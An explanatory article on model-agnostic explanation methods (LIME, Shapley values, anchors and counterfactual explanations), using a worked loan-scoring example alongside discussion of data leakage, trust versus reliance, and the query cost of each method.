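# Model-agnostic explanation methods and whether users should act on a model's predictions

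## Trusting a model and trusting one of its predictions

Model-agnostic explanation methods explain a machine-learning model's output by feeding the model inputs and recording its outputs. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from examples, called training data, instead of following rules that a person wrote. Given a patient's symptoms or a photograph, it returns a prediction, often with a probability. Most models are black boxes, meaning that users can supply inputs and see outputs but cannot see or follow how the model gets from one to the other. The owner may keep the internals secret, or they may be visible but consist of millions of numbers that nobody can interpret.

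An explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs is called "model-agnostic" because it works for any model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the explanation method LIME. They wanted it to be model-agnostic because many of the best classifiers had no readable internals, and because people choosing between different kinds of models need to compare them on the same terms.

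The paper also distinguishes two meanings of trust. A person may trust a prediction enough to act on it, or may trust a model to behave reasonably once it is deployed on real cases. In a hospital, a committee chooses a model once, while a doctor decides whether to act on its output for every patient.

Whether to trust a model and whether to trust one of its predictions are separate questions, and their answers can differ. Suppose a clinic tests two models for predicting flu on the records of 1,000 past patients. One uses symptoms and gets 900 right. The other predicts flu for anyone seen on a Monday, because the clinic tends to book suspected flu cases that day, and gets 930 right. The clinic should deploy the symptom model, since the booking habit may end. But the symptom model is still wrong about 100 patients, and a doctor who follows it for one of them treats the wrong illness. While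 the habit lasts, the Monday model is right about most patients, though for a bad reason, so a doctor who rejects all its predictions will mostly be rejecting correct ones.

Explanations can likewise be local or global. A local explanation covers one prediction. It might show that sneezing and headache counted towards flu for a particular patient, while the absence of fatigue counted against it. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many inputs. Neither can replace the other, because a feature that matters greatly across all patients may play no part in a particular case. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed explaining the single prediction to help the doctor decide, and a representative selection of predictions to help the committee decide.

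### What a test score leaves open

Developers usually judge a model by holding back part of their labelled data, training on the rest, and counting correct predictions on the held-out part. A good score shows that the model did more than memorise its examples. It supports deployment only if the data accurately represent the process they come from, that process does not change much over time, and the metric reflects what people want from the model, assumptions that Jacovi and Miller (2020) spell out in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. Held-out data offer little protection when these assumptions fail, because they normally come from the same source as the training data, and a flaw in that source then raises the score.

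Leakage is such a flaw. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the answer that should not legitimately be available to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a patient ID that correlates heavily with the diagnosis. *Breast Cancer Identification* (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008) gives a first-hand account of this kind of leak in the data of a competition to detect breast cancer from images. Of the 1,712 patients in the training set, 118 had cancer. The rate was 36% among the 254 patients with ID numbers below 20,000 and 1% among the 414 with numbers between 100,000 and 500,000. None of the more than a thousand patients with numbers above 4,870,000 had cancer. The organisers later explained that they had combined examples from different periods to get more cancer cases.

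The pattern also held in the competition's test data, so using it raised a model's test score. One task was to list as many patients as possible who were certain to be healthy. Models without the ID typically included a patient with cancer within about the first 200 names, while models with the ID listed around 1,100 before including one. They would lose all of that advantage at a hospital that numbers its patients differently.

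Deleting the ID would not have fixed the problem. Perlich and colleagues took only the image regions without cancer and tried to infer a patient's ID group from the 117 image features that the organisers supplied. For two of the four groups they reached an AUC of 0.865 and 0.75. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member; guessing gives 0.5.) Any reasonable model could therefore infer something about a patient's source, and so about the likely cancer rate, from the images alone. The team concluded that all reported results were probably inflated. Ribeiro and colleagues hoped that an explanation would expose the leak by listing the patient ID among the reasons, but it can do so only if the ID is one of the features. Otherwise it would list image features, which hardly anybody would find suspicious because the organisers never disclosed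 what they meant. Perlich and colleagues found the leak by examining the data with few preconceptions, not by explaining a model.

A model can also go wrong without any leak, through a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not where the model will be used. This does harm when there is a distribution shift, meaning that the data the model is later used on differs from the data it was trained and tested on. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It scored 94.0% on held-out messages but only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would score 50% because the classes were equal in size. The word "Posting", which is part of the message header, occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A second version,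 trained after many such features were removed, scored lower on the held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out score would have selected the model that did worse on the web pages.

Even a representative test can measure the wrong thing. A publisher that recommends articles can measure how accurately a model predicts clicks, but it wants readers to come back next month. A model that relies on signs of clickbait may predict clicks more accurately and drive readers away. Fairness is also hard to measure. Jacovi and Miller point out that it has several formal measures, that each captures a different part of what people mean by the word, and that no model can satisfy them all.

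Test scores are still useful evidence. Developers can build a test set to check one specific claim, such as that a model performs equally well for people of different races. Ribeiro and colleagues offer explanations to complement accuracy measurements, not replace them.

### What an average leaves open

Suppose the test was flawless and the symptom model is right for 90% of patients. The patient the doctor is treating may belong to a group for which the model is nearly always right, or to one for which it does no better than chance.

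Jacovi and Miller illustrate this with two models that each get half of a set of yes-or-no cases right. One answers at random. The other is right more often for some kinds of case than for others, and an explanation reveals which. As an extreme example, a credit model might always be right about applicants under 40 and always wrong about older ones. A loan officer who knows this can follow the model's predictions for the younger applicants, reverse them for the older ones and always be right, although the model's accuracy is still 50%. On their account, trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct predictions from its incorrect ones, rather than trusting its general performance.

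A model's probabilities can supply part of that pattern if they are calibrated, meaning that a share p of the predictions made with probability p come true. A doctor using a calibrated model has good reason to treat a prediction at 0.55 differently from one at 0.98. But calibration is a property of groups of cases. A model that assigns 0.9 to every prediction and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, even though its probabilities don't show which predictions are wrong. Developers also have to measure calibration on a dataset, so leakage and shift can distort the result, as they can for accuracy.

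A better average also does not guarantee steadier answers. *SO-Arena* (2026) scored 18 models on performance and separately on reliability, which depends in part on whether a model keeps its answer when only the order of the options changes. Performance and reliability sometimes rise together, but the two most reliable models ranked sixth and eighth in performance.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

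So far "trust" has covered both what people feel about a model and what they do with it, but research on automation separates the two. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of following the output when making a decision. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own skill also affect what they do. People can trust and rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

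Lee and See also apply the word calibration to people, whose trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They add a second property, specificity, which is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. A doctor who gives every output of a 90% accurate model the same 90% trust is well calibrated overall, but that trust doesn't help the doctor identify the cases the model handles badly.

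A questionnaire about trust is a poor measure of how well people use a model, because trusting a model is different from relying on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and noted that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or distrust one they nevertheless have to use. Researchers therefore look at people's decisions. Overreliance is following a wrong prediction, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means following the right predictions and overriding the wrong ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that both are necessary, since a person who accepts every prediction never underrelies but still follows the wrong ones.

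Experimenters apply these definitions in different ways. Raees and Papangelis found that in ten of the 22 experiments, researchers compared only the final decision with the advice. Under this method, if a person and a model both start out wrong and the person's answer stays wrong, that counts as overreliance, although the advice may have changed nothing. In another ten experiments, researchers used a stricter method that also took account of the person's initial answer. They excluded such cases and examined how people who began wrong responded to right advice, and how people who began right responded to wrong advice.

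Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to defining appropriate reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. People don't know the outcome when they decide, and counting errors afterwards can make underreliance look like overreliance. Suppose a person and a model disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. The model is right in 70, but nothing in the cases shows which 70. A person who follows the model in 80 cases, picked blindly, can expect 38 errors, 24 from following wrong predictions and 14 from rejecting right ones. Overreliance looks like the main fault, but the person relied on the model too little, because following it every time would have produced only 30 errors. Guo and colleagues see this contradiction in published experiments, where people with a model did worse than the model alone, yet most of their lost performance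 came from accepting its mistakes.

Their alternative starts from the reliance level, the probability that a person chooses the model's recommendation given that it differs from their own:

γ = Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H]

Here a is the final decision, y^AI the model's recommendation and y^H the person's own. The appropriate level of reliance is that of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations and picks whichever has the higher expected payoff. A person above that level overrelies, and a person below it underrelies. A person may also follow the model the right number of times but in the wrong cases, a separate failure that Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. An explanation might reduce this loss, but by their reasoning only because people are not perfectly rational. The explanation is derived from the case and the recommendation, so it would give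 a perfectly rational decision-maker no new information. Experiments still commonly define overreliance and underreliance by outcome. Those definitions are adequate for describing a single decision after the fact, but measuring total over- and underreliance requires comparing the person's results with what they could have achieved.

Some studies test whether a person with a model does better than the person alone, which anyone can achieve by copying a model that is better than they are. A stricter test is synergy, which requires the person and the model together to do better than either would alone.

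### Warranted trust and the argument from adoption

Increasing users' trust is not always an improvement, because they can trust a model more than it deserves. Explanations of a faulty model should make users distrust it more. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, and they define trustworthiness relative to a stated "contract", such as being accurate or not discriminating by race. If users trust a diagnostic tool because of its polished interface, their trust is unwarranted even if the tool is good, since they would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse behind the same interface. Researchers can test for this by measuring people's trust, secretly making the model better or worse, and measuring again. The trust is warranted only if it changes with the model.

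Ribeiro and colleagues also argued that explanations help adoption, because people who do not trust a model or a prediction will not use it. They cited evidence that explanations can increase the acceptance of film recommendations. Increasing acceptance is a different aim from helping people decide whether to act on a prediction. Higher acceptance benefits the model's supplier whether or not the predictions are right, but it benefits the person deciding only to the extent that the predictions they accept are right.

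The premise also looks weaker than it did in 2016. In a Quinnipiac University poll (2026), 51% of Americans reported using AI for research, while 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports rising use and falling trust among more than 49,000 software developers. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 84% of them use AI tools or plan to, and 46% do not trust the tools' accuracy. Surveys like these measure use, which is different from reliance, since a developer may ask an assistant for code every day and still test each piece before keeping it.

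## How to explain a prediction without looking inside the model

A person who can only query a model can learn a lot about one of its predictions by feeding it changed copies of the input, called perturbations, and comparing the outputs. Four widely used methods rely on perturbations. LIME and Shapley values are feature attributions, which give each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. Anchors are if-then rules stating which parts of the input are enough to produce the prediction. Counterfactual explanations describe a small change to the input that would have led to a different prediction.

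To see how the methods differ, suppose a lender uses a model to score each applicant's risk of default and refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or more. The model takes three yes-or-no features: a late payment on record (A), high debt (B) and a certain postcode (C). The postcode never changes the score, so the four combinations of A and B describe the whole model.

| Late payment (A) | High debt (B) | Score | Decision |
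|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.10 | approve |
| yes | no | 0.30 | approve |
| no | yes | 0.20 | approve |
| yes | yes | 0.70 | refuse |

An applicant with all three features scores 0.70, and the lender refuses the loan. The late payment adds 0.20 to the score of someone with low debt and 0.50 to the score of someone with high debt. Because its effect depends on debt, any method that gives a single number for the late payment's contribution to the score needs a way to combine these two effects.

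### LIME: a simple model fitted near one input

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", imitates the model near one input with a surrogate model simple enough to read. It first divides the input into interpretable components, which need not be the features the model uses. A text classifier may convert words into long lists of numbers, but LIME works with the presence or absence of each word. For images, the components are "super-pixels", connected patches of similar pixels. The choice of components limits what an explanation can reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of patches can explain because the tone runs through all of them.

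LIME then draws N perturbations. For each one, it randomly chooses how many and which components to keep, removes the rest, and queries the model. O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* illustrates this with a photograph of a tree frog. LIME turns some of the super-pixels grey and records the model's probability of "tree frog" for each altered picture. LIME explains each possible answer separately. The model also gave the frog picture a small probability of "pool table", and the explanation for that answer highlighted the frog's hands and eyes, which resemble billiard balls on a green background.

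Perturbations that resemble the original should count for more, so LIME weights each one with a proximity kernel:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original input, z the perturbation, D a measure of the distance between them and σ the kernel width. An unchanged copy has weight 1, and the weight falls towards 0 with distance. A small σ makes it fall quickly. LIME then looks for the linear model g that minimises the weighted squared error

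L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f(z) is the black box's output and z′ is the list of ones and zeros recording which components the perturbation kept. A linear model with hundreds of weights would be unreadable, so LIME allows at most K weights that differ from zero. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long. LIME instead selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes many weights to zero, and then fits the weights of the selected components by least squares.

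The loan model has only eight combinations of features, so LIME can query them all. If all eight count equally, the best linear fit gives the late payment a weight of 0.35, high debt 0.25 and the postcode 0. If the kernel is so narrow that only the applicant and the three copies lacking one feature matter, the weights are 0.50, 0.40 and 0. These are the drops in the score when a single feature is removed, from 0.70 to 0.20 without the late payment and to 0.30 without the high debt. LIME's weight for the late payment is an average of its effect alongside high debt (0.50) and its effect without it (0.20). Equal weighting gives the midpoint, 0.35, and narrowing the kernel moves the average towards 0.50.

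The equally weighted fit gives the applicant 0.625 instead of 0.70 and is off by 0.075 for every other combination too. The narrow fit is exact for the applicant and for every copy that lacks one feature, but it gives a person with none of the features a default risk of −0.20. LIME can measure its error on the perturbations it has drawn, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this estimate to the user. The estimate matters most where the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, because no linear explanation will be faithful there.

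The user has to choose K, N and σ. Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10 in simulations and to 6 or 10, depending on the task, when people read the explanations. For the loan applicant, K = 1 would leave only the late payment, and the reader would not learn that a late payment without high debt leads to approval. A larger N reduces sampling error but requires more queries. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 perturbations per explanation.

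The kernel width is the hardest to choose. LIME's default, which *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also uses for its comparisons, is three quarters of the square root of the number of features. If the distance between the applicant and a copy is the square root of the number of features removed, this default gives weights of about 0.39 and 0.29 in the loan example, between the two fits above. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports a width of 0.1, but for copies made by adding random noise to the feature values, so its distances are not comparable with those in the loan example. There, a width of 0.1 would give a copy lacking one feature a weight of e^−100, practically zero. A width therefore means little unless the distance measure and the way the copies were made are reported with it.

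*Green LIME* (2025) recommends a small width where the model's output changes in a highly non-linear way, but notes that users who do not know the shape of the model can hardly tell whether it does. There is no settled way to choose the width, and a bad choice can produce conflicting explanations in repeated runs. Some variants set the width automatically. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes OptiLIME, which looks for a width that balances fidelity (how closely the explanation matches the model) against stability between runs. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* replaces the linear fit with a non-linear one called HF-LIME, which had a lower error than LIME for three types of classifier on data about diabetes and wine. However, a non-linear surrogate lacks the single fixed weight per feature that made LIME easy to read.

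A LIME explanation shows roughly how the model's score changes for inputs near the one being explained, and whoever sets the kernel decides what counts as near.

### Shapley values: dividing the score among the features

Shapley values replace the choice of a neighbourhood with a fixed rule for averaging. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game fairly among its players. In an explanation, the features are the players and the model's score is what they win together. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

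φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features, |S| the number in S, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to the score when the features in S are already there. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that a feature adds when the features arrive one at a time in random order.

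The late payment adds 0.20 to the score when it comes before the high debt and 0.50 when it comes after. Each case makes up half of all orders, so the late payment's Shapley value is the average, 0.35. High debt adds 0.10 when it comes before the late payment and 0.40 when it comes after, which averages 0.25. The postcode never adds anything, so its value is 0. The three values add up to 0.60, the difference between the applicant's score and the score of someone with none of the features.

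These Shapley values equal the weights of the equally weighted linear fit only because no interaction in the loan model involves more than two features. If a model instead returned 0.60 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, each feature would have a Shapley value of 0.20, but a weight of 0.15 in the equally weighted fit and 0.60 in the fit with the very narrow kernel.

The case for Shapley values rests on a uniqueness theorem. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, state it in terms of four axioms:

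- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the difference between the score with all features and the score with none.
- *Symmetry*: two features that always add the same amount get the same value.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- *Linearity*: if a lender averages the scores of two models, the values for the combined model are the averages of the values for each.

No other way of dividing the score satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used a related set of properties. One of them is consistency: if a lender changes the model so that a late payment adds at least as much as before in every combination, its value must not fall. They also showed that LIME and Shapley values belong to one family, because both explain a prediction with a linear function of features that are either present or absent. LIME's usual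 kernel does not produce Shapley values, but a different one does:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

Here |z′| is the number of features present, and C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many from M. The weight is infinite when all features or none are present, so the fit must be exact in those two cases. Lundberg and Lee called their explanations SHAP values and this way of estimating them Kernel SHAP. For the loan model, the fit must equal 0.10 with no features present and 0.70 with all three. The other six combinations have equal weight, and the fit gives SHAP values of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.

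LIME gives a copy of the input less weight the more features it has lost. The Shapley kernel gives the same weight to a copy that has lost one feature as to a copy that has only one left, and much less to those in between, so its weights have little to do with how close a copy is to the original. With 15 features, a copy that keeps 1 or 14 of them counts 1,716 times as much as a copy that keeps 7. Shapley values are local in the sense that they divide one prediction among the features, but they depend on the model's output for inputs that look nothing like the case being explained.

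Because of this, the two methods can disagree even about the direction of an effect. Lundberg and Lee describe a model that gives a sickness score of 5 to a patient with either fever or cough, 2 to a patient with both and 0 to a patient with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of +1, which splits the score of 2 evenly. LIME with a very narrow kernel would give each symptom −3, because removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. When Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit for the score between the symptoms, their answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. This is evidence about how people divide credit, but a doctor who wants to know how the score would change without the fever needs LIME's value of −3.

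### How to fill in an absent feature

The formula requires the score when a feature is absent, but most models do not accept inputs with gaps. In the loan example, "absent" has so far meant "no": no late payment, no high debt. That amounts to comparing the applicant with an ideal customer. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values differently, by comparison with the average prediction. When only the features in S are known, v(S) is the model's expected output given those features:

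v(S) = E[ f(z) | z_S ]

This expectation is difficult to estimate, but two assumptions simplify the task. If the features are independent of one another, one can fill in the missing ones with values from other people in the data and average the model's outputs. If the model is also linear, one can fill in each missing feature with its average value and query the model once. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that Kernel SHAP fills in missing features from a fixed reference by default, and so assumes independence. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) treats how to remove features as a separate choice that the user has to make.

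The choice of how to fill the gaps can change the explanation completely. Suppose half of the lender's applicants have high debt and half live in postcode C, with debt independent of postcode. Everyone in postcode C has a late payment on record, and nobody elsewhere does. The average score is then 0.325, so the Shapley values for an applicant who scores 0.70 must add up to the difference, 0.375. Three ways of filling the gaps give three different sets of Shapley values for the same applicant and model.

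| Meaning of "absent" | Starting score | Late payment | High debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is "no" | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Values from other applicants, ignoring correlations | 0.325 | 0.2125 | 0.1625 | 0 |
| Values expected given the known features | 0.325 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the postcode has the same value as the late payment, although the model never uses the postcode. Knowing the postcode reveals whether there was a late payment, and that changes the expected score. An investigator who suspects discrimination by neighbourhood may want to see this connection, but it would mislead a developer checking which inputs the model uses. High debt also replaces the late payment as the largest contribution.

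The uniqueness theorem fixes one way of dividing the score once v(S) is given for every set. Each row of the table satisfies all four axioms for its own v, so the theorem does not determine which row to use. An attribution is hard to interpret unless it comes with the reference used.

Shapley values measure how much each feature contributed to the gap between this score and a stated reference score. They don't depend on the lender's threshold. If the lender refused applicants at 0.15 instead of 0.5, the values would stay the same, but the applicant would then need to have neither the late payment nor the high debt to get the loan.

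### Anchors: conditions that are enough

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) address a weakness of LIME, their earlier method. A LIME explanation does not show which other inputs it applies to. For example, LIME may give "not" a positive weight in a review that calls a film "not bad", and a reader may wrongly assume that "not" also counts as positive in "not good". An anchor is a rule that states when it applies. In this example, the rule is that if a text contains both "not" and "bad", the model will almost always predict a positive review.

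Two quantities describe such a rule. Let D be a distribution of perturbations around the input x, and let A be a rule that x satisfies. Precision is the share of perturbations satisfying the rule for which the model makes the same prediction as for x:

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A )

Coverage is the share of all perturbations that satisfy the rule:

cov(A) = P( z satisfies A )

A rule counts as an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold τ, usually 0.95. Since the method can only estimate precision from samples, it requires the rule to pass the threshold with a high probability, 1 − δ. Among the rules that pass, it looks for the one with the highest coverage.

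Suppose each of the loan applicant's features is present in half of the perturbations, independently of the others. "Late payment" alone has a precision of 0.5, because the model refuses only the half that also have high debt. "High debt" alone also has a precision of 0.5, and "postcode C" has 0.25. "Late payment and high debt" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25, so it is an anchor. Adding the postcode keeps the precision at 1 but halves the coverage, so the method selects the shorter rule.

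The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It has to find the candidate with the highest precision without wasting queries, which is a multi-armed bandit problem. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on each candidate's precision. It queries the model on new samples for the leading candidate and its strongest rival until the leader's lower bound is close enough to the rival's upper bound. A wrong early choice could spoil the final rule, so the method keeps several candidates at each step, ten in the original experiments.

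Like Shapley values, anchors depend on how the perturbations are generated. If 96% of the perturbed applicants had high debt, "late payment" alone would have a precision of 0.96 and would qualify as an anchor. A late payment would then seem enough for a refusal, even though the model approves every applicant with a late payment and low debt.

For data from the Lending Club website, one rule from the 2018 experiments was that a FICO credit score of 649 or less leads to the prediction "bad loan". For scores from 649 to 699, the model predicted a good loan if the amount was between $5,400 and $10,000. Predictions close to a decision boundary need longer rules. A model estimated a 57% probability that one man earned more than $50,000 a year, and the anchor for that prediction used nine of the twelve facts in his record. Such a rule applies to hardly anyone else, although the reader can tell from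 its length that the prediction is fragile. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a linear explanation may be more useful in such cases.

In a simulation, users saw one explanation and then predicted the model's output for other loans. Users who applied an anchor wherever its conditions held were right in 97% to nearly 100% of those cases, depending on the model. Users who applied a LIME explanation to every loan, however different, were right in 77% to 80%. Part of this advantage arose because anchor users made no prediction for loans outside the anchor, which covered only 17% to 29% of loans on average. When the simulated LIME users also skipped enough doubtful cases to match the anchor users' precision, neither method consistently covered more cases across the datasets. Real users could not choose which cases to skip as well as the simulated ones, because the simulation used the test data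 to set the cut-off.

Two anchors conflict when they cover the same case but predict different outcomes. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this unlikely, partly because each anchor has high precision and partly because they proposed showing users a selected set with little overlap. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their set-up with the same three datasets, generated an anchor for every validation case and found conflicts for every dataset and model, including lending. High precision alone therefore does not prevent conflicts, though the test did not cover selected sets.

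An anchor shows a user which facts are sufficient for the prediction. If the anchor for a loan refusal is "late payment and high debt", a loan officer who doubts the refusal knows that both entries need checking and that a mistake in the postcode would not matter. The anchor does not show how close the score was to the threshold.

### Counterfactual explanations: changes that reverse the decision

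The refused applicant may care less about what was sufficient for the refusal than about what would have to change. A counterfactual explanation identifies such a change. For example, without the late payment, the score would have been 0.20 and the lender would have approved the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people affected by automated decisions. They wanted to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result. These explanations require no understanding of the model's internals and let a company keep them secret.

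The method searches for an altered input x′ that gets the desired output y′ and stays as close as possible to the original x:

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, the second penalises distance, and λ sets the balance between them. The software starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, and raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Starting from several random points leads to different solutions, which can serve as alternative explanations.

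The distance d decides what counts as a small change. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, meaning the typical distance of people's values from the median. If incomes typically deviate from the median by £10,000 and the number of credit cards by one, then earning £5,000 more is half as large a change as giving up a card. Adding up absolute differences, instead of their squares, also tends to leave most features untouched, which makes the explanation shorter.

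They tested the distance on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their score on the LSAT entrance exam and their race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. With plain squared distances, the search produced impossible values, such as a race of −0.3. Forcing race to be 0 or 1 fixed this but caused other problems, including an earlier grade average of −1.6. With the recommended distance, the explanations were sensible. One student's predicted grade would have been average if they had scored 34.0 on the LSAT. A black student's would have been average if they had scored 33.5 and been white.

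Nobody can make the change that the last explanation describes, but it may be the most valuable of the set because it shows that the prediction depends on race and gives the student grounds to contest it. Someone who wants a loan next year needs explanations with changes they can make, while someone who wants to challenge a decision or find an error in the data needs to see every feature that could have reversed the decision.

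The recommended distance also needs an adjustment for the loan example, because it divides by the median absolute deviation, which is zero for a yes-or-no feature unless the two answers are exactly equally common. If each change counts as one step instead, the applicant has two equally close counterfactuals. Removing the late payment lowers the score to 0.20, and removing the high debt lowers it to 0.30. Either change alone reverses the refusal, but the applicant can act only on the debt, since the late payment has already happened. The late payment nevertheless has the larger Shapley value, 0.35 compared with 0.25 for the debt.

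Lenders in the United States must give people they refuse the "principal reasons" for the decision. According to Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, lenders typically pick the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public lending datasets and specified which changes to the features were possible. For example, people cannot change their age at will, and they cannot lengthen their account history without getting older. The researchers then checked whether changing any one of the top four features could reverse a refusal. For a logistic regression model on one of the datasets, 92.7% of LIME explanations and 77.3% of SHAP explanations contained no such feature.

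The explanation methods were only part of the problem. Of the people refused by that model, 22.2% could not have reversed the decision with any permitted change, and another 36.8% would have had to change several features at once. Even a perfect list of single features could have helped only the remaining 41.0%. SHAP's lists included a useful feature for 22.7%, and LIME's for 7.3%. Removing unchangeable features from the SHAP lists raised its share only to 29.7%, because changing many of the changeable features would not have altered the decision.

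Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a responsiveness score, the share of feasible changes to a feature that lead to approval. For the loan applicant, high debt scores 1, the postcode scores 0, and the late payment scores 0 because it can't feasibly be changed. Even this score doesn't show how far to change a feature or in which direction. One applicant in their data was using 99% of the available credit. The model would have approved this applicant at 66%, rejected them at 55%, and approved them again below about 50%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less. An adviser would need to give the exact range, and a developer who found such cases would have reason to doubt the model.

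A counterfactual also describes only the model. Paying off debt might lower the score without making the applicant any more likely to repay, and the advice holds only as long as the lender keeps the same model.

### What the explanations cost in queries

For all four methods, querying the model usually takes the most time or money. A model with three yes-or-no features has only eight possible inputs, so a method can query them all and compute every explanation exactly. With 20 such features there are about a million combinations, and with 30 more than a billion, so the methods have to sample them.

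LIME's running time is the number of perturbations multiplied by the time per query, regardless of the size of the training data. In 2016, explaining a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop with 5,000 perturbations, while explaining one image classification by a large neural network took around ten minutes. Some users now use far fewer perturbations. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* used 200 per explanation for both LIME and Kernel SHAP. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so, other things being equal, it is almost nine times as large with 200 perturbations as with 15,000. *Green LIME* uses the statistical theory of experimental design to choose perturbations, instead of choosing them at random, so that each query provides more information.

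Estimates of Shapley values have improved more. Many recent estimators use paired sampling, which matches each query about a set of features with a query about all the others. In the loan example, a, b and c are the Shapley values of the late payment, high debt and the third feature. The scores with all features and with none differ by 0.60, so a + b + c = 0.60. The score is 0.30 with only the late payment and 0.20 with only the other two features, so a − b − c = 0.10. It is 0.20 with only high debt and 0.30 with only the other two, so b − a − c = −0.10. Solving these equations gives a = 0.35, b = 0.25 and c = 0 after six queries instead of eight. The result is exact if no interaction involves more than two features, and the saving grows quickly with the number of features.

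Fumagalli and colleagues explained why pairing also helps with more complex models. Part of a model's behaviour is the same for a set of features and its complement. This part doesn't affect the Shapley values, and pairing cancels it out. Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the part that remains. They compared it with ten other estimators on eight tasks, using roughly 100 queries per feature, and it had the best average rank. For a dataset with 30 features, it needed 2,281 queries, while an exact calculation would take more than a billion. Its mean squared error on that dataset was about an eighth of that of LeverageSHAP, an improved version of Kernel SHAP. On each of the four tasks with the fewest features, including this one, at least one other estimator was more accurate than OddSHAP.

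These estimators decide which kinds of query to make before any results come in. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses earlier results to choose each new pair of queries, picking the pair that should reduce the remaining uncertainty the most. An earlier method of this kind could take hours or days because choosing the queries was so slow. ShapleyOG cuts this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. It takes less total computing time than the fixed schemes when each query takes at least about a tenth of a second and a few thousand queries are enough. For a credit model that responds in a thousandth of a second, making more queries with a fixed scheme may still be a better use of time.

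Anchors need thousands of queries, because the search has to estimate the precision of many candidate rules. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 0.18 seconds per explanation for a model of boosted decision trees that predicted income, and 513 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 classifying film reviews. They store unfinished rules from earlier explanations and adapt them to similar new inputs. This cut the number of samples by 32% to 87% and the time for Llama 3 to 59 seconds, but the rules for Llama 3 grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions on average. *ReasonX* (2026) avoids the repeated queries by reading rules from a decision tree that imitates the model. It is ten to a hundred times faster than the anchor search, but it returns no rule when the tree is not confident enough about the case.

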